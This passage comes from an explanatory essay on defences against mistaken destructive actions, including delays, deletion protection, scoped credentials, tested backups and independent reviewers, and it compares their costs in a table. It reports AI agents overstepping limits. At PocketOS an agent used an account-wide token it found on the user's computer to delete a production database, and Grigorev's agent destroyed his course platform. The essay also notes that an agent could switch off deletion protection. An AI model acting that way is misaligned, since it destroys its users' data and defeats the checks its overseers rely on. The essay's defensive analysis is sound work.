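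The same could happen with orders-2. Suppose colleagues set up an empty replacement so the shop can reopen, and two days later someone restores the old database over it. The restoration brings back 1.2 million rows and erases two days of new orders. Restoring the old data separately and then combining it with the new orders would be safer.

Whether undo works can depend on details people rarely think about. In the same tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered a draft from a richer text editor. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act on its own.

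### Messages, payments and secrets

Raskin's rule was narrower than his title suggests: "when a user is deleting their work, you always mean undo." It doesn't cover actions that reach other people. Deleting a public message doesn't make its readers forget it, and a backup can't make a leaked password secret again. Changing the password limits further harm but doesn't reverse anything someone has already done with it.

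A mistaken payment can be corrected if the recipient sends the money back. Waghmare and Sufi call an action compensable if a further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost. A shop purchase usually qualifies because the shop can refund it, but Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders did not, since recovering the money took more than two years of litigation.

Software can plan in advance how to undo or offset its actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares these compensating steps when it sets up an agent's workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. This helps when a booking fails halfway. It is less useful after a mistaken approval, because every step succeeds and nothing triggers the reversal until a person discovers the error.

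For actions like these, a cancellable delay can help. The system waits after approval before it acts, and anyone with permission can cancel in the meantime. Citibank's staff found their error during a routine review the next day, so an overnight hold could have kept the money in the bank. Delays are less welcome when speed matters, and one of Raskin's readers objected to delaying email because people use it for urgent business.

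A delay also doesn't by itself correct a false belief. The engineer could still believe after 48 hours that the right shop is closing. The wait is more useful if the system tells other people, such as everyone who has used orders-2 in the past month, what is about to happen.

The people who need a delay can sometimes skip it. Railway (2025) introduced a 48-hour wait before it permanently deletes a project, but customers can choose "Force delete" if they are "absolutely sure". A customer may be absolutely sure and still be mistaken, as the officer in Hawaii was.

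### Deletion protection and limited credentials

Deletion protection is a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off, so a single delete command fails even if an approver has agreed to it. But the engineer who wants to delete orders-2 can turn the protection off and try again, and so can an agent that has permission to change the setting.

If the company protects only its important databases, the refusal gives an engineer who thinks orders-2 is a spare copy a reason to ask why someone protected it. The engineer has no such reason if every database is protected, because the refusal is then routine. The protection is stronger when only a different person can remove it, because that person may not share the engineer's belief.

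Limited credentials restrict what an agent can reach. The agent at PocketOS found a Railway token, a credential for the API, on the user's computer. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers can limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, such as a test system. The token the agent found gave access to the whole account. If it had covered only a test environment, Railway would have refused to delete the production database, whatever the agent or its user believed.

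Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind of token to choose, so the easiest option gave too much access. Even a well-chosen limit has to let an agent do its job, and an agent that clears out unused production databases needs permission to delete production databases. Its credentials will stop it from deleting orders-2 only if somebody has already decided that orders-2 is off limits. A narrow token also does little good if a broader one is stored on the same computer.

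### What Grigorev changed

Alexey Grigorev adopted several of these defences after his agent destroyed the DataTalks.Club course platform, and he lists them in his newsletter, alexeyondata. Some add effort, some add information and some make a loss recoverable.

He made deletion harder by turning on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He acknowledges that someone can remove it from the command line and describes it as friction. He also stores backups in an Amazon storage bucket, which nobody can delete without emptying it first. Deletion protection would have interrupted "terraform destroy" and given him a chance to look again, but he might still not have seen his mistake. If the duplicates had come from a configuration with protection turned on, they would have been protected too, so he would have expected a refusal.

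He gets more information by reviewing every Terraform plan himself. Agents no longer run commands, and he carries out every destructive action by hand, which also adds effort. He also moved Terraform's state file from his computer to Amazon's storage service, S3. Terraform now has an up-to-date record of what exists whichever computer he uses, so it shouldn't create a duplicate platform again. This doesn't make "terraform destroy" any safer, because the shared file lists the production platform.

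To make a loss recoverable, he created backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so "terraform destroy" can't delete them along with the database. He also keeps copies in S3 with versioning, which preserves earlier versions of a file when someone deletes it.

Grigorev now tests the backups too. AWS makes one at 2 a.m., and about an hour later a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program counts the rows in one table to check that the database works, then stops the database to save money. Grigorev keeps this copy until the next night's test succeeds. Before the incident, he had never fully tested restoring a backup.

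Of these changes, the backups would help most if Grigorev read an accurate plan, misunderstood the situation and approved it. However, the incident happened at about 11 p.m., so restoring a backup from 2 a.m. would lose 21 hours of students' work. The test could also pass after a mistake deleted half the rows, since it only checks that the database can answer a query. And if the backups are in the same AWS account as the database, an agent with full access could delete them with a different command. Grigorev is considering separate accounts for development and production on his new website, which would keep an error in one from affecting the other.

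### When a second reviewer helps

A colleague who knows which shop is closing can stop the deletion of orders-2 before any of this is needed, but one who knows only what the engineer has told them will probably agree to the deletion, much as Citibank's three reviewers all held the same false belief about their software.

Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose separately. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

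Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* summarises a study in a children's hospital. Most nurses did the required double-checks, but rarely independently. Primed checks, in which one nurse gives the other information that may influence the check, made little difference to the number or severity of errors. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, according to the abstract on IVTeam, a website about intravenous treatment.

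When nurses double-checked medicines without being required to, errors were rarer and less serious. Perhaps they checked more carefully because they had chosen to. But the study was observational, and nurses may also have double-checked more often when they had plenty of time, which could itself explain the difference.

A required check can easily become a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes*, a study of children's wards, found that primed checks had developed as a way to get two signatures. One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

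The evidence for double-checking in general is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies. Zhao and colleagues report that only three were of good quality, and that one of those linked double-checking to a significant reduction in errors. Another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks.

AI reviewers can also share blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate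 models and among models from the same developer. Replacing a weak reviewer with a stronger one may therefore catch more errors overall, but more of the errors that remain may be ones both models make.

A different model may still catch more errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured the share of defects reported by either of two reviewers that both reported. That share was 52.2 per cent for two reviews by the same model and 37 to 46 per cent for reviews by different models. These figures don't include defects that both reviewers missed, so they don't establish how many more errors a second model would stop.

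The information an AI reviewer gets may matter more than which model it is. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer given only another agent's code can check whether the code is consistent with itself, but not whether it does what someone wanted. Similarly, a reviewer that sees only "delete orders-2, the closed shop's database" has nothing to compare it with. It needs the original request, direct access to the database's current state and, ideally, the company's list of shops that are closing. It also helps to ask the reviewer "What still uses orders-2?" before showing it the engineer's answer.

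The table matches these defences, and the confirmation steps and previews from earlier sections, to the errors they address.

| Error | Defence | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the wrong object | A confirmation step that draws attention to the object's identity | A few seconds each time | The person copies the name or clicks without looking |
| A false belief that the system's own data contradicts | A preview showing the contradicting fact | Design work and reading time | The preview is wrong, out of date or unread |
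| A false belief that only other people can correct | A reviewer with independent information | A second person's time | The reviewer relies on the first person's description |
| A mistaken deletion that people discover later | Undo or soft delete | Storage, and data that stays longer than someone may want | The period ends too soon, or another route skips it |
| A mistaken message or payment | A cancellable delay | Slower action | Nobody learns anything new in time, or someone skips the wait |
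| A single command that would delete something important | Deletion protection | An extra step for every legitimate deletion | The same mistaken person or agent turns it off |
| An agent acting outside its task | Limited credentials | Setup time and some blocked work | The task needs broad access, or the agent finds a broader credential |
| A command that deletes the data and its usual backups | Independent backups | Storage and regular testing | Recent changes are missing, or the same credentials can delete the backups |
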